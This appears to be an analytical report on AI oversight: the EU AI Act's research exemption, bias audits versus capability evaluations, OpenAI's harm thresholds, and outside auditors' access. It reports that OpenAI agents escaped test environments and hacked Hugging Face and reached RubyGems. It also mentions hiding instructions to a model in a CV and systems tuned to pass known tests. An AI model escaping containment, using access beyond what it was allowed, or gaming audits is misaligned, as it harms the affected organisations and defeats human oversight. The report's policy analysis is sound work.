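Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Recalls also have a weakness that comes from product law. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the model in question and was now using another. A recall removes one model, but the problem may lie in how the company trains and tests all its models.

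The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk products from August 2026, but it postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU can already enforce the rules it added for frontier models, but a maker of hiring software does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements that were central to the original proposal.

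The first test of the new powers concerns the agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

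### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not exempt research, but the final Act does. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* reproduces the Act's explanation. The Act does not cover models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. It also does not apply to product research, testing and development until the company sells the product or puts it into service. The stated aim is to protect scientific freedom and avoid undermining research.

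The second part, read literally, covers a safety test of an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", organised around the moment something enters the market. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

There are also arguments that the Act applies before a model is released. By the Commission's own account, the duties start at pre-training, long before any sale. According to Lexis+, a Commission question-and-answer paper also accepts that some duties, including one to notify, relate to the development stage. These duties would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reads the exemption as ending when a company first puts a model to use, even if only its own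 staff use it. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) likewise argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

Another argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes, and an agent inside Hugging Face's systems was operating in the real world. But "real-world conditions" seems to refer to trials that a company plans outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned this one.

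The Commission probably has the better case for a model that a company later sells, because the early duties apply to a product that reaches the market. Its case is weaker for the internal research model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI never meant to release it. The Commission has at least acted as if the law covers some testing. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the later incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

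If the narrow reading wins, the law will treat a model as a concern only from its release, as the companies largely did in 2023. A developer could then keep its most dangerous tests outside the Act by running them on models it never intends to sell. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident, but warn that the next incident may not be reportable.

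## What do bias audits examine that capability evaluations leave out?

Bias auditors look for the people a system harms in ordinary use, often because it works badly. Capability evaluators look for what a model could do in capable hands, and the agents that the European Commission is looking into, for example, could hack well enough to break into other organisations. Michigan's MIDAS system had far less ability, and capability evaluators would have found nothing alarming in it, but it wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

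### Harm from systems that do not work

MIDAS is the first case in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which argues that policymakers, journalists and even critics of AI tended to assume that the products on sale worked. People who assume this will weigh a product's benefits against its harms, but a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh.

Raji and colleagues started from a public list of over 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the harm, and sorted the failures into four kinds.

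| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Researchers claimed that their software could predict criminality from a photograph of a face |
| Engineering | Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after discarding two thirds of its records as faulty |
| After deployment | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches |
| Communication | ScaleFactor sold software to replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand |

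In another case, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English tests for foreign students in Britain. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, started cancelling visas without being able to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 were classed wrongly.

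This argument also applies to bias audits. Raji and colleagues point out that audits of hiring tools mostly check the four-fifths rule and rarely check whether the tool predicts job performance. Given enough applicants, a tool that picked them at random would usually pass, because it would select every group at about the same rate. The ProPublica and Gender Shades audits did better because they compared the software's outputs with an outside record, which would have exposed a product that failed equally for everyone.

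After the test of Amazon's face-recognition product on members of Congress, Amazon said the testers should have required more confidence for a match. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon's own blog posts and sales campaigns had used settings of 80% or 85%. The advice to raise the setting was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known about it. A tester who wanted to show the product's full ability would have chosen the best setting and reported fewer errors. That result would have been correct but quite misleading about how the police were using the product.

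In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an AI system "extremely premature", since a system has to work before it can work too well. That part of their argument has held up poorly, because by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the agents were also malfunctioning, since the attack gained them nothing. A model can be capable enough to break into a company and unreliable enough to do it by mistake, so evidence of dangerous ability doesn't show that a product works as its maker claims.

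The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied the functionality argument to general-purpose models. It warned that some failures may appear only in real use, so even an informative test of a model cannot establish whether products built on it work. Epoch AI's results support this, since even the top models on its index fell short of its standard for employees.

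### Why fairness depends on the setting

Computer scientists like to treat a program as a sealed part, with known inputs and outputs, that other people can reuse anywhere. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that this habit makes technical remedies for unfairness ineffective and sometimes dangerous, because fairness also depends on the people and institutions around the program. They described five "traps" for researchers:

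- **Framing:** studying the algorithm and leaving out the people who act on its results
- **Portability:** assuming that a system that is fair in one place will be fair in another
- **Formalism:** reducing fairness to a formula
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how people change their behaviour once the system arrives
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology

Selbst and colleagues advised designers to include people within the boundary of the system. At Barcelona's employment agency, for example, an auditor who tested only the commercial platform would have missed the staff who chose the search terms and the shortlist. Gender Shades is open to the same objection because its error rates, which come from portraits of politicians, do not show what happens to a woman after a camera labels her a man.

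An auditor can't study every setting in which a general-purpose model is used, because there may be thousands and the developer doesn't know most of them. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by separating three levels of harm. Speech recognition, for instance, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is a fault in the model. If a court uses the software to produce transcripts, the harm depends on whether anybody corrects the mistakes before the transcripts become the official record. Over many cases, the errors could add to the legal disadvantages that Black Americans already face. A test of the model alone would measure only the first level, the mistakes in recognizing speech.

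Raman and colleagues therefore argue that companies that make a model available should disclose whom they supply and study how their development choices affect fairness. Companies that build the model into products are closer to the users, so they should share information about those users and test the product in its setting. Neither group would have to meet a fixed threshold, such as a selection rate of 80%, in every context.

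A company can satisfy a duty like this without making anything fairer, as employers can under New York's law. Raman and colleagues concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability, but point to companies that changed their products after embarrassing audits. Their approach makes the most sense for the developer, which cannot calculate an impact ratio for decisions it never sees. It is less convincing for an employer, which knows it is hiring people and could be required to meet a numerical standard.

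They also think that safety, like fairness, depends on how people use a model. This is less of a problem for capability evaluators, at least when they test hacking, because code that breaks into a browser works no matter who asked for it. A ranking of people, however, is fair or unfair only as part of someone's decision.

### What OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers an ability only if it could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There must also be a plausible way for the harm to occur, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

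Suppose that biased hiring software cost two million applicants $10,000 each in lost pay. The total would be $20 billion, while "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Even a $200 billion loss would probably fail two of the other conditions, because employers discriminated long before they had frontier models, and lost pay builds up slowly and can be paid back. The definition would also exclude the false accusations in Michigan.

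OpenAI explains that it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work covers lesser harms, and mentions work on preventing bias in its products. A high bar is reasonable for a rule that can halt a model's development, since a company that had to stop for every kind of harm would soon find reasons to ignore the rule. But OpenAI's framework sets no level of unfairness that would require action, a gap that mirrors the sixth claim against the bias auditors.

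OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal duties, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The $20 billion in lost pay would exceed the dollar threshold, but it would come from millions of separate decisions. The document covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but does not list discrimination.

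The main framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the breach and to Astra's hacking ability. Neither gives OpenAI a reason to include the harms of ordinary use, so a broader definition seems unlikely.

### Independence and access

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test, named them and published the results without needing anyone's permission. Working this way also meant that they saw only one label for each photograph. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes how such limited access restricts what an auditor can do.

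No auditor can try every input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. An outside auditor also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to write malware, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. For example, a hiring tool might mark women down for career breaks and up for something irrelevant, and still select men and women at the same rate. A company that knows the test in advance can adjust the system's answers to pass it without changing the reasoning.

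Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access would let them study the model's internal workings and train it further, which can reveal dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access would give them the training data, code, documents and results of the company's own tests, and may be more useful for studying bias. Obermeyer and colleagues explained the health algorithm's bias without examining any weights, because they had the data and knew that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict cost.

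Developers worry that auditors would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers leaks possible but unlikely, and adds that helping outsiders could strain a company's staff.

That paper, from January 2026, found that outside evaluators typically got limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by METR, Apollo Research, and the American and British governments' AI institutes as examples of deeper access. They also observe that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them.

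Nearly all outside testing depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI promises outside tests of a model's abilities only if it decides that the model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company agrees to them or pays for them. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can now demand access by law.

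In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that such evaluators see what a company's own senior risk assessors or alignment researchers see. It warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they hope for more work or become close to the staff, and that too much company control over their notes could undermine the assessment. By November, there were already tensions over what the evaluators could publish.

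Researchers can still work without an invitation, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models may lose their accounts or face legal threats. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith testing. Working uninvited also suits bias auditors better than capability evaluators. Facchini could measure a preference for elite graduates from the models' ordinary answers, but someone measuring a model's full hacking ability needs a version that rarely refuses, which usually only the developer can supply.

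### A language model that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer gives a language model a job description and several hundred applications. The model scores each applicant, and a recruiter interviews those with the highest scores. The table shows which problems a bias audit and a capability evaluation would each probably reveal.

| Problem | Bias audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The tool selects women less often than men | Yes, if the employer has recorded applicants' sex | No |
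| A different name on the same application changes the score | Yes, if the auditor submits matched applications | No |
| High scorers are no better at the job than low scorers | Usually not | No |
| An applicant raises a score by hiding instructions to the model in a CV | Usually not | Only if testers try to manipulate the model |
| Many employers' tools reject the same people | Not from one employer's records | No |
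| The model could break into the employer's network if it had the right tools | No | Yes, with enough elicitation |

The last problem becomes more relevant to hiring if the employer also lets the model open files, search the staff database and send emails. The employer's bias auditor would have no reason to test for it and would have to rely on whatever the developer had published about the model.

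A capability evaluator might also test how well the model compares long documents. A high score would show that the model could rank applicants competently with a careful prompt and plenty of computation. But the employer may be using a two-line prompt and the cheapest settings, so the score would be weak evidence about the tool that applicants face.

Raman and colleagues list the fifth problem among harms to society. If one employer's tool unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers use the same model, or different models with the same bias. If models ranked applicants with the same preference for elite universities that Facchini found in investment decisions, applicants from other universities would be at a disadvantage in one application after another.

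To find the third problem, the employer would have to compare applicants' scores with how well they later did the job. It normally has this information only for the people it hired, and the model gave most of them high scores. It could also hire some low scorers, which few employers would want to do, or ask experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores. Managers' ratings of their staff may be biased too, so a tool that predicted those ratings accurately could have the same fault as the health algorithm, which accurately predicted the wrong thing.
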